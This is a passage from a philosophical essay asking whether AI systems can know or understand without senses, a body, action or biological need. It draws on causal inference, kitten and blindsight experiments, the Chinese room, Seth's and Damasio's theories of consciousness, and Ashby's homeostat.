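Robots that use language models show more precisely what the body adds. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started as a model trained on text and images from the web. Researchers then trained it further on recordings of a robot arm at work, so that it produced movements as well as words. In situations that the robot data had not covered, it succeeded about twice as often as an earlier system. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked up a rock. No robot recording had taught it that, so it must have learned from the web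 what can serve as a hammer. But its developers found that training on web data gave the robot no new movements. It could only apply the movements in its robot data to new objects and for new purposes.

### Which knowledge needs which sense?

Evidence from people and from machines suggests roughly the same division between knowledge that needs senses or a body and knowledge that doesn't. Knowledge of what kind of thing something is, what it is for, what it resembles and why it is the way it is can be possible without the sense that usually supplies it. For example, blind people can explain why fire engines are all the same colour, and a model without hands can choose a rock as a hammer. Someone who knows some of these facts can infer others or learn them from what people say.

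Isolated facts about appearance are harder to learn without sight. Nothing else implies that elephants are grey, and sighted people seldom mention it. But a blind person needs to hear it only once, so not knowing it is a gap in her information rather than an obstacle to her understanding. A language model trained on a large part of everything ever written has probably read that elephants are grey.

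Skills are different, because nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description, and the robot-control model RT-2 needed recordings of movement to learn to move a robot. If knowing how to ride counts as knowledge, then that knowledge requires a body, or at least acquiring it does. But a copy of RT-2's trained network on another computer would have the skill without ever having been in a robot, just as Swampman, the duplicate of Davidson created by lightning in his thought experiment, would be able to ride Davidson's bicycle. Description also seems unable to convey what red looks like or how pain feels, unless Chalmers is right to suggest, tentatively, that a model processing an image file written out as text is already, in a way, sensing it.

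A model without senses could therefore understand what arsenic does, how it gets into groundwater and why the villagers must not drink from the well, but it could not know how the poisoning feels.

These findings are seriously limited because every person studied had a body and several working senses. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes a blind three-year-old, Kelli, who raised her hands when told to "look up". Sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back. When the researchers told Kelli that she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said that she could look, she felt it all over. She had learned a visual word by connecting it to her hands. Blind adults may have understood a good deal about the shapes of animals in a similar way, by stroking a cat and extending what they felt to a lion. The studies show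 that no single sense is necessary for understanding, but a mind may still need at least one.

No human case can settle whether understanding is possible without any senses, because a child with no senses at all would almost certainly never learn a word. The child's failure would reflect how people come to understand, and would leave open whether something else could reach the same understanding another way. Text-only language models are the nearest thing to a test, but a poor one, because all their training text came from people who could see, hear or touch.

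Most of the systems people now ask about are not in that position. The agent that runs the village's water supply has no eyes or hands, but its sensor responds to the toxin, its valve stops the flow, and the next reading shows whether closing the valve worked. If the body requirement is only for senses and a way to act, the agent meets it. Someone who thinks it still doesn't understand the water must mean it needs a body that can feel, or one it could lose.

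## Can a system learn causes without acting?

A program that only receives readings from the village's water supply never finds out what would happen if someone closed a valve, unlike the agent that runs the supply. Some people think this difference matters more than whether a system has eyes or hands, because they believe only a being that acts can understand causes. This version of the claim that understanding requires a body is the easiest to test.

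Goddu and colleagues argue that prediction alone, however many observations it draws on, cannot give anyone the idea of making something happen. Their example is a pattern of coloured lights on a wall, which go green, yellow, red, and then green again. After a few rounds, anyone can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. Humans learn, they say, by making the differences that they need and want to make in their lives.

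Their view combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Knowing causes requires data from interventions, which are cases where somebody changes something instead of just watching it.
- The knower must have made those interventions herself.
- She must have made them out of need.

### Two lamps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. An example of the first is what a symptom indicates about a disease, of the second whether taking an aspirin will stop a headache, and of the third whether it was the aspirin that stopped it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl says that statistics from observation alone cannot answer questions about doing, and experiments alone cannot answer questions about what would have happened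 otherwise.

Two lamps on a wall show why. Call the left one X and the right one Y, and write 1 for on and 0 for off. Each lamp is on half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Both are therefore on 45% of the time, and someone who sees that X is on should expect Y to be on with this probability:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

At least three wirings would produce these figures. X may go on and off at random and send Y a signal that arrives correctly nine times in ten. Y may go on and off at random and control X in the same way. Or a hidden switch may control X directly and Y through a wire that transmits correctly nine times in ten. Someone who only watched the lamps could not tell which wiring was in place, however long they watched.

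Pearl writes do(X = 1) for switching X on from outside, which overrides whatever normally controls it. If X controls Y, Y then comes on with probability 0.9. If Y controls X, switching X on doesn't affect Y, which is still on half the time.

| Probability | X controls Y | Y controls X | Hidden switch controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is on when we see X on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is on when we switch X on | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
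| X is on when we switch Y on | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A few tries are usually enough. Finding Y on in nine out of ten tests with X switched on is about 40 times as likely if X controls Y as it is under either of the other wirings.

Experiments can't answer every causal question either. Suppose we have established that lamp X controls lamp Y through a wire. The wire may reverse the signal 10% of the time, or Y may follow X 80% of the time and otherwise go on or off at random with equal chance. Every experiment on the lamps would give the same probabilities in both cases. Now suppose both lamps are on, and we ask whether Y would have been on if X had been off. In the first case, the answer is no, because the wire evidently didn't reverse the signal this time. In the second, there is a one in nine chance that Y came on at random and would have been on anyway.

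Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the lamp example is typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem implies that, for almost any system of causes, complete data about one level leave some questions at the next level open, however much computing power is available. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions.

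This supports the traffic-light argument up to a point. But Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible in general, because assumptions can make up for missing experiments. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that the subject needs assumptions beyond those required for studying associations. The usual method, according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), is to assume that the true system belongs to some narrower class. If X always comes on a second before Y, for example, and we assume that causes come before their effects, then Y doesn't control X. (A hidden switch could still control both.)

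Causal knowledge requires either interventions or assumptions that can replace them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". We know that the moon causes tides, although nobody has ever moved it to test this. Goddu and colleagues could fairly answer that physicists learned about forces partly by pushing and dropping smaller things.

The theorem also applies to beings that act. A villager who says that the well made her goats sick implies that they would have stayed healthy if they hadn't drunk from it. She can't repeat that morning to check, so she has to rely on assumptions about goats and wells, however much experience she has of acting. Action alone therefore can't explain how people answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

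### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known evidence that a creature must act for itself comes from an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked round in a harness while the other rode in a basket on the far side, which a linkage moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only one produced the changes by walking.

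The researchers then tested whether the kittens could use their eyes to guide their movements. When someone carried an active kitten down towards a surface, it put out its paws, but a passive kitten did not. The researchers also placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. Active kittens stepped to the shallow side every time, while passive kittens chose more or less at random. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens performed normally.

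Hein, Held and a colleague later tested kittens that had one eye open while walking and the other open while being carried. The kittens passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, so the passive animals did not fail just because they were generally timid or weak. But other laboratories had difficulty repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that passive kittens learn little because they stop paying attention. In their study, kittens that watched toy cars race round a track learned, without walking, to tell the deep side from the shallow one.

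Research on adults followed a similar course. Held found that people adapted to prisms that shifted their view if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other researchers then found some adaptation without any movement. By the late 1970s, most researchers on the subject thought that moving oneself helps but isn't necessary.

Even if Held and Hein were right, their result is about a special kind of causal knowledge. The passive kittens failed to learn how to fit their own movements to what they saw, and watching another kitten walk could hardly have taught them what their own legs do. It doesn't follow that a kitten, or anything else, has to move a lamp to learn what the lamp affects. The passive kittens were also at an unusual disadvantage, because they saw the effects of their partners' steps but had no record of which step had produced which effect. Someone who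 reads about an experiment normally learns both what was done and what happened as a result.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Suppose the caretaker of the building with the two lamps keeps a logbook. Some entries say that lamp X was on at nine o'clock. Others say that he switched X on at a time he had chosen at random. A program that learns to predict the next entry will do best if it treats the two kinds differently. After "X was on", it should expect Y to be on with probability 0.9. After "switched X on", it should expect Y to be on with probability 0.9 if X controls Y, but 0.5 if it doesn't. A program that learns these probabilities has learned what would happen if somebody intervened, even though it has only made predictions.

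So the claim about prediction holds for observations that contain no interventions, like the lights on the wall, but not for all observations. Text is full of interventions, because people write down what they did to an engine, a patient or a cake, and what happened next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it doesn't make its data merely observational.

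Records of other people's actions can still mislead a reader about causes. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug for a disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. Resistant patients who take the drug survive, and everyone else who takes it dies. Nearly all the resistant patients, and none of the others, have high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure. In this population, 74% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would survive if nobody did.

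Prescribing a drug is an action, but a reader who counted survivors would get the drug's average effect backwards, and so would the doctors if they counted survivors on their own wards. An action is informative when the person's reasons for choosing it are connected with the outcome only through the action itself. The caretaker's hat ensures this for his lamps. The probability of Y given do(X = 1) is the same whoever switches X on.

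Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a system could learn to experiment by imitation alone. They used an artificial world with five variables, A to E, and new causal links in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn to test what it affected, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. A neural network learned to imitate the expert's moves from records, without making any moves of its own. In these records, D never affected E, even indirectly.

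The researchers then let the network act in worlds where E depended mostly on D or on a variable that affected E through D. When its task was to raise E, the network carried out the experiments, used the new link, and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any strategy based on correlations. The network had to intervene to discover how each new world worked, but it had learned how to do so entirely from the expert's records.

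Researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only to predict text. It had to change an object and check the result to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. The researchers gave it four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then solve cases where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

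These are early results from small, simplified environments, and the researchers picked the worked examples that helped the language model most. They expect systems that also learn from their own actions to do better. But one clear success is enough to refute the claim that a system must act before it can learn how to find causes.

Goddu and colleagues might answer that the network has learned what follows what after a certain kind of entry but still has no idea of *making* something happen. But they described causal understanding as knowing what produces a sequence or what would change it, and the network could find out what would change E. If the idea of making also includes what it is like to push something and see it move, a system without experience lacks that part, just as Mary knows all about red except what it looks like.

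### How well do current models investigate?

Language models have improved a great deal since Chinchilla, but tests of their causal reasoning still find serious weaknesses. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) says that they struggle with counterfactuals (questions about what would have happened if something had been different) and attributes this to training on factual data alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because people can't observe what didn't happen either.

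*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) presents a harder test, in which models have to choose their own experiments. Each task describes a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The model can adjust about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The names and story are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so a model can't solve the task by remembering what fertiliser usually does.

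A model passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair and it gives a roughly correct account of the causes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it was among the best models on a separate set of tasks in which the researchers specified the causal question. Knowing what to investigate seems to be a different skill from answering a given question.

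No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss, or more than 6% of those in which a treatment helped some plants or patients and harmed others. Some models also had trouble keeping track of what they had found, because each saw only its latest result and its own notes. When the researchers let GPT-6 Astra see the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

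A simple procedure repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. The procedure ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output and then tested them. Nobody would say that it understands greenhouses, and it couldn't explain the causes well. The language models explained the causes better, but even when they had found a repair that worked, their explanations were correct only 55% of the time. Making successful interventions is therefore not enough for understanding.

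I don't think these results show that models lack causal understanding because they have no life or body. GPT-6 Astra repaired 83% of the systems whose cause it could reach through only one setting, and 78% of those where one control improved the reported output but not the real one. A general inability to learn from experiments would not explain those successes. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues compared the models with other procedures rather than with people, so it's unclear how well a person would do with 25 unfamiliar controls and 15 tries. The worlds are also artificial, so success in them wouldn't show that a model could find out why a real greenhouse was failing.

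### Does it matter why one acts?

None of this evidence supports the claim that a knower has to intervene out of need. Both kittens in each of Held and Hein's pairs needed food and warmth, so a difference in need can't explain why only one of them learned. The expert that Lampinen and colleagues' network imitated was a program that set the variables in a fixed order and needed nothing from them.

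Need can even make actions less informative. Someone who takes aspirin only for her worst headaches may notice that her headaches last longer on the days she takes it, and conclude that aspirin prolongs them. She would learn more if she sometimes tossed a coin to decide whether to take it. Medical researchers do much the same in randomised trials, assigning the drug by chance so that neither the patients' needs nor the doctors' hopes affect the comparison.

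Goddu and colleagues also cite research on child development, which suggests that people's idea of a cause grows out of their experience of goal-directed actions. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how children acquire the idea. Goddu and colleagues add that these actions include other people's as well as the child's own, which makes it harder to insist that every knower must have acted for herself.

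Need does help explain why anyone looks for a cause. The models looked for the fault in the greenhouse because the researchers had told them its output had dropped and asked them to repair it. A villager whose goats are sick looks for the cause without being asked.

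## Is biological need a condition of knowledge or of consciousness?

The villager whose goats are sick also feels worried about them. Much of the recent writing that ties mind to life is about this kind of conscious experience and contains little about knowledge, but people easily move from claims about one to claims about the other. Pope Leo XIV does so in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, quoted in the essay *Don't dethrone consciousness!* He writes that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain, and that they "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the perspective in which people grow in wisdom. The essay agrees that language models aren't conscious but holds that we can still consider them intelligent.

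On a definition that many people take from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Biological naturalism, in its strongest form, is the view that only living things are conscious. An argument from that view to a conclusion about knowledge looks like this:

1. Only living things are conscious.
2. AI systems are not alive.
3. So AI systems are not conscious.
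4. Only conscious beings know or understand anything.
5. So AI systems do not know or understand anything.

The first three steps are not about knowledge, so the conclusion depends on the fourth. For comparison, only birds have feathers and bats are not birds, so bats have no feathers. It doesn't follow that bats can't fly, because flying doesn't require feathers. Biological naturalists have argued at length for the first step, while people who borrow their conclusion often leave the fourth unstated.

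### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this family in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers conclude that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that a program understood the story if it drew the same conclusion.

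Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room where people pass him a story and some questions in Chinese. He uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the shapes of those he has received. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

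According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like a single nerve cell in a brain, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics responded that his brain might then be running a second mind that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle found that idea absurd. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, agree with him about the original room, but only because its rulebook is too crude to contain a model of how meanings are related. They think language models do contain one.

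The robot reply proposes adding a camera and limbs to the computer. Searle first pointed out that this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the limbs, but he sees only characters and doesn't know what they are connected to. If he is right, the agent that runs the village's water supply gains no understanding from its sensor and valve. A defender of the robot reply can answer that a symbol is connected to the world by its causal history, whether or not the man inside the robot knows that history.

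Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument was about meaning. He wrote about intentionality, the way a thought is about something, and hardly mentioned consciousness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he linked the two by arguing that a brain state is a mental state only if it could in principle become conscious. He later described the Chinese room as showing that a program is not enough for either intentionality or consciousness.

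The example doesn't separate meaning from consciousness. The man in the room lacks the experience of following a story, but he also lacks many abilities. If someone asked him in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he couldn't say. If a note in Chinese told him to take the hamburger from a tray, he wouldn't know what to pick up. Readers who judge that he doesn't understand may be responding to the missing experience or to the missing abilities, and only a judgment based on the missing experience would support step 4.

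### Biological powers

Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He held that brains produce understanding through their biology, much as plants carry out photosynthesis through theirs, and that anything else that understood would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have such powers. But he argued that a program simulating every nerve cell would reproduce only the pattern of firing, not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

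A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that a simulated calculator really adds. Pain may be more like rain in this respect, but knowledge seems more like addition, since a real villager can rely on the result when a simulated chemist correctly works out what is in a sample. Someone who thinks that knowing includes experience will group knowledge with rain, but that repeats step 4.

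Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't support the claim that understanding requires biological need. He attributed understanding to the brain's causal powers, but he never identified those powers or tied them to need. A brain that a machine permanently supplied with blood and sugar would have nothing to seek or avoid, but it would still have the right chemistry.

### Seth on living bodies

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth gives biological need a much larger role, though in an account of consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues against the assumption that the right computations would be enough to make a system conscious. In a well-known thought experiment that supports this assumption, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour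 never changes, and it is hard to believe that her consciousness disappears at some point.

Seth doubts that anyone could make such parts. Nerve cells signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of the electrical spikes that the cells use to communicate also seem to protect them from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. So in a brain, sending signals and staying alive are partly the same activity. Computer engineers, by contrast, keep software separate from hardware so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth says these points make the assumption less plausible but don't disprove it.

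His positive case, which he has developed over many years, goes roughly as follows:

1. A brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the predictions that fail.
2. It also predicts signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat and blood chemistry, and uses those predictions to keep the body in a state that it can survive.
3. Emotions, moods and a basic feeling of being alive are what this regulation is like for the creature itself.
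4. The regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves.
5. So consciousness probably depends on being a living, self-maintaining thing.

Even sympathetic readers object to parts of Seth's argument. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, suggests that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. The argument also has a gap before its last step. People's feelings may well grow out of keeping a body alive, but this doesn't show that every possible experience must.

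Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that knowledge requires biological need. Seth defines intelligence as what a system can do, in particular its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and says that intelligence and consciousness could in principle occur separately. Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*, October 2026) that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Someone who agrees, and who counts knowing things as part of intelligence, should expect that some machines could know a great deal without feeling anything.

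### Damasio on feeling

In *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* (2026), Damasio argues from the anatomy of nerves that the body regulates itself in a special way. The fibres that carry sight and sound have a thick insulating sheath, but those that monitor the inside of the body are mostly bare, so chemicals in the blood can act on them directly. Damasio traces pain, nausea, hunger and relief to this contact, and thinks such feelings are the basis of all experience. In Eagleman's summary of the argument about AI, a system without metabolism has nothing to protect and therefore no stakes, without stakes it has no feeling, and without feeling it has no consciousness. Damasio is willing to imagine future machines that are vulnerable in the way bodies are.

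His clinical evidence concerns the brainstem, where signals from the heart and lungs first arrive. Damage to one small area there can abolish consciousness. People who lose large parts of the cortex may lose language, memory or sight but remain conscious, so someone can lose much of what she knows and still have experiences. Step 4 would instead need evidence that losing experience removes knowledge. Comatose patients can't provide it, because they can't do anything that would reveal whether they still know things.

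Eagleman finds the account of human feeling impressive but is less sure that feeling explains consciousness. He thinks "feeling" may just be another name for what needs explaining, since one can still ask why these signals between body and brain feel like anything.

### Must machines lack it, and does consciousness need it?

Each such theory ties consciousness to some biological property. In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether ordinary AI systems must lack that property, and whether consciousness really requires it.

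One candidate is metabolism. If a robot that charges itself from a solar panel doesn't count as having one, the word must mean something narrower, and Godfrey-Smith has pointed to the spontaneous motion of molecules in cells. Schwitzgebel sees little argument that consciousness needs this. (Godfrey-Smith replied that he had been describing what might explain consciousness in animals, which is a more modest aim than saying what every conscious thing must have.)

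Seth's candidate is autopoiesis, or self-production. Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that checks itself for defects, orders replacement parts and snaps them into place. Seth answers that this robot depends on ready-made components, and that a robot that made its own from raw materials would be much closer to a living thing. Schwitzgebel replies that people depend on ready-made components too, since they must get some amino acids and vitamins from food. He concludes that being biological is a matter of degree. Cao, Gottlieb and Moore propose that a conscious being must have a good of its own, with internal states that evaluate how things are going for it. Schwitzgebel thinks a sophisticated robot might have such states, and finds it unclear why consciousness should require valuing things rather than just registering them.

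He thinks that biological naturalists still lack a rigorous argument that consciousness requires autopoiesis or any similar property. Showing that a property is distinctive of life doesn't show that experience depends on it. To draw a conclusion about knowledge, they would also have to show that knowledge depends on experience.

### Blindsight

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) explains Block's distinction between two senses of "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Knowledge may well require something like access consciousness, because information that could never affect what someone says, infers or does would be of no use to them. But Seth and Damasio write about phenomenal consciousness, so an argument that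 relied on their work for step 1 and on access consciousness for step 4 would be invalid, because it would use "conscious" in two senses.

Some people with brain damage seem to have visual information without visual experience. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said that he saw nothing in most of the left half of his field of view. When they pressed him to guess, he could point to lights there quite accurately and, if the letters were large enough, tell an X from an O. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported that another patient, T.N., whose strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides, walked down a corridor around boxes and chairs that he said he couldn't see.

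It is debatable whether D.B. knew that the letter was an X. He was right too often for it to be luck, but he thought he was guessing, so on the traditional analysis he lacked the belief. Radford's quiz contestant, who also thinks he is guessing, raises the same difficulty. The requirement that a knower be able to use what she has is a better test, and Navindra Persaud and his colleagues tried a version of it in 2007 with another patient, G.Y. After each answer about his blind field, G.Y. bet either a small or a large sum that he was right. He was right about 70% of the time but bet high on only about half of his correct answers, so whatever guided his answers did very little to guide his bets. He would have earned more by betting high every time.

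Ordinary blindsight therefore shows that people can use information without conscious experience. This is more than lucky guessing, but it isn't clearly knowledge. Some researchers doubt that experience is absent. Ian Phillips argues that patients with blindsight have faint, degraded conscious vision and are cautious about calling it seeing. Some patients do report a vague sense that something moved.

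Block suggested a better, though imaginary, case for step 4: a "superblindsighter" who has trained himself to answer without prompting. When there is an X in his blind field, the thought that there is an X simply comes to him, as the time sometimes comes to people who haven't looked at a clock. He trusts these thoughts because they have nearly always been right, and he bets and acts on them. It would be odd to deny that he knows there is an X, although he has no visual experience of it. If he is possible, someone can know a particular fact about what is in front of him without experiencing it. But he is otherwise an ordinary conscious man, and his thought about the X may be conscious too, so the case doesn't show that a being with no experience at all could know something.

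### What a sleeper knows

A villager who knows that the well is poisoned still knows it in dreamless sleep, and she doesn't have to learn it again in the morning. Knowledge therefore doesn't require present experience, so anyone who defends step 4 has to weaken it to say that a knower must be *capable* of experience. The weaker version would still exclude machines if Seth is right that they can't be conscious.

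Searle held a view of this kind in 1992. He discussed a man in dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. At that moment, Searle said, there is only a state of the man's brain, which counts as a belief because it can cause a conscious thought. Brain processes that could never cause one, he said, are no more mental than the insulation of nerve fibres. He therefore denied that English speakers unconsciously know the grammatical rules that they reliably follow but can't bring to mind, though many linguists would say that they do.

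Searle's sleeper has two capacities. When he wakes, he can think consciously about Denver being the capital of Colorado, and he can use that fact, for example to address a letter to the state government. A functionalist would say that the second capacity makes his state a belief. People have both capacities together, so the example can't show which one matters. A machine that stored a fact, reasoned from it and acted on it without any possibility of experience would have only the second, but it is disputed whether such a machine would have knowledge.

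### Does meaning need someone to experience it?

Step 4 therefore needs an argument about the nature of knowledge or understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote, argues from normal usage, in which, he says, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires some awareness. People may have used the words this way, but until recently every speaker they met was conscious, so they didn't have to decide whether the words apply to a speaker that isn't.

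In *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, Masi (2026) distinguishes the ability to handle meanings competently from intrinsic meaning, which is meaning for somebody. He gives the example of a drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. The ink stays the same, so he concludes that the meaning comes from the mind that sees it. He also argues that training a model on people's judgments can't give it meanings of its own, because the people supply the connection to the world. In his view, people get that connection from experience. He says that nobody who has never tasted an apple can learn the taste from a description.

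The apple example supports step 4 only for a limited kind of knowledge. Knowing what an apple tastes like requires having experiences almost by definition, so if biological naturalism is true, no ordinary computer knows it. But knowing that apple seeds contain a compound that releases cyanide requires no particular taste or feeling, and it is hard to think of an experience that understanding prime numbers depends on. The drawing shows that the same marks can be interpreted in two ways, but not that interpreting them requires experience, since a program can also describe both the vase and the faces. Masi also lists mistakes by language models, many of them now out of date, but he accepts that such failures don't prove that the models lack consciousness or intrinsic meaning. He presents his thesis as plausible rather than proven.

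Another argument that understanding requires conscious experience starts from what understanding feels like. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagines a Frenchman and an Englishman, who each speak only their own language, listening to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ greatly because only the Frenchman understands. The description is convincing, but the feeling of understanding could be a sign of understanding rather than part of it, and it is not a very reliable sign. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked, which suggests they had felt they understood more than they could explain. The experiment shows that explaining is a better test of understanding than feeling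 is, but it doesn't show whether someone could understand without the feeling.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi hold that language models already have understanding without experience. They distinguish the structure of meaning, which is how concepts depend on one another and on context, from conscious access to it. Their main example is the mathematical idea of a group, which grew out of Évariste Galois's conscious work. Once he had introduced it, groups had many properties that no one had thought of. They also argue that Jackson's Mary, who knows all the science of colour before she first sees red, gains only a new way to access something she already understood.

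The example of groups shows at most that facts about groups may hold whether or not anyone is aware of them. The same is true of facts about the far side of the moon, and in neither case does it follow that something unconscious understands them. Their stronger evidence is that a language model can translate an unpublished poem in the style of another poet, which requires keeping track of how each word affects the sense of the others. They say that calling this a mere simulation of understanding would require an independent test that the model fails, and that no such test exists if meaning is structural. Masi would say that experience is the test. Neither side can refute the other simply by defining meaning so that it does or doesn't require experience.

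The examples of sleep and the superblindsighter support separating knowledge from experience, though neither involves a mind that has never experienced anything. Someone who accepts everything Seth and Damasio say about consciousness can therefore consistently hold that the water agent feels nothing but still knows there is arsenic in the well. To deny that the agent knows this, she has to defend step 4 on other grounds.

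## Can a machine have needs of its own?

If only a being with needs can know anything, today's machines probably know nothing. But this requirement would rule out machines permanently only if nobody could build one with needs. Engineers have been working on a counterpart of biological need since the 1940s.

### Ashby's homeostat

In March 1948, at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, the psychiatrist William Ross Ashby finished a machine he called the homeostat. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb control units, each with a magnet on top that could swing to either side of centre like a compass needle. Each unit sent the other three a current that depended on its magnet's position, and the currents it received pushed its own magnet one way or the other. According to Strix Research, a personal website, there were 32 settings for the direction and strength of these influences.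 With some settings the magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, while with others they moved further from it.

An operator could choose the settings by hand, but Ashby also gave each unit a stepping switch. If a magnet swung too far, the switch moved to its next position and replaced the unit's settings with others that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations, and the machine kept trying them until one held all the magnets near the centre. If Ashby then reversed a connection, so that a push that used to move a magnet towards the centre now moved it away, the search began again.

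In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked why behaviour usually changes for the better when an animal learns. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, dab at it or walk almost into it, but later it sits where it is comfortably warm. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps certain variables, such as body temperature, within the limits of survival. The homeostat similarly kept the positions of its magnets within limits. He compared the process to natural selection, because unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves and be replaced by stable ones, just as unsuccessful animals die, can't breed and are replaced by successful ones. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, he said that the homeostat really thought, at least in the sense that it acted on its own.

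A kitten dies if it gets much too hot, but a homeostat stays intact even when a magnet is stuck at the end of its swing. Keeping the magnets within limits mattered to Ashby, but the machine's survival didn't depend on it. The homeostat also learned very little about its surroundings. It kept no record of why a setting had worked, so if an old disturbance returned, it had to search at random again.

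### Food that changes its value

Reinforcement learning improves behaviour less blindly, by making a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score, or reward. An engineer usually decides what earns a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed that in animals, what counts as a reward depends on the state of the body.

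On their theory, each internal state that a body regulates, such as its temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, which is its ideal level. Drive is the distance of the internal states from their set points, and the reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings. For a single variable with level *h* and a set point of 100, the simplest version is:

drive = |100 − *h*|

reward = drive before − drive after

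Suppose that a meal always adds 20 units:

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| 85 | 105 | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 | 115 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

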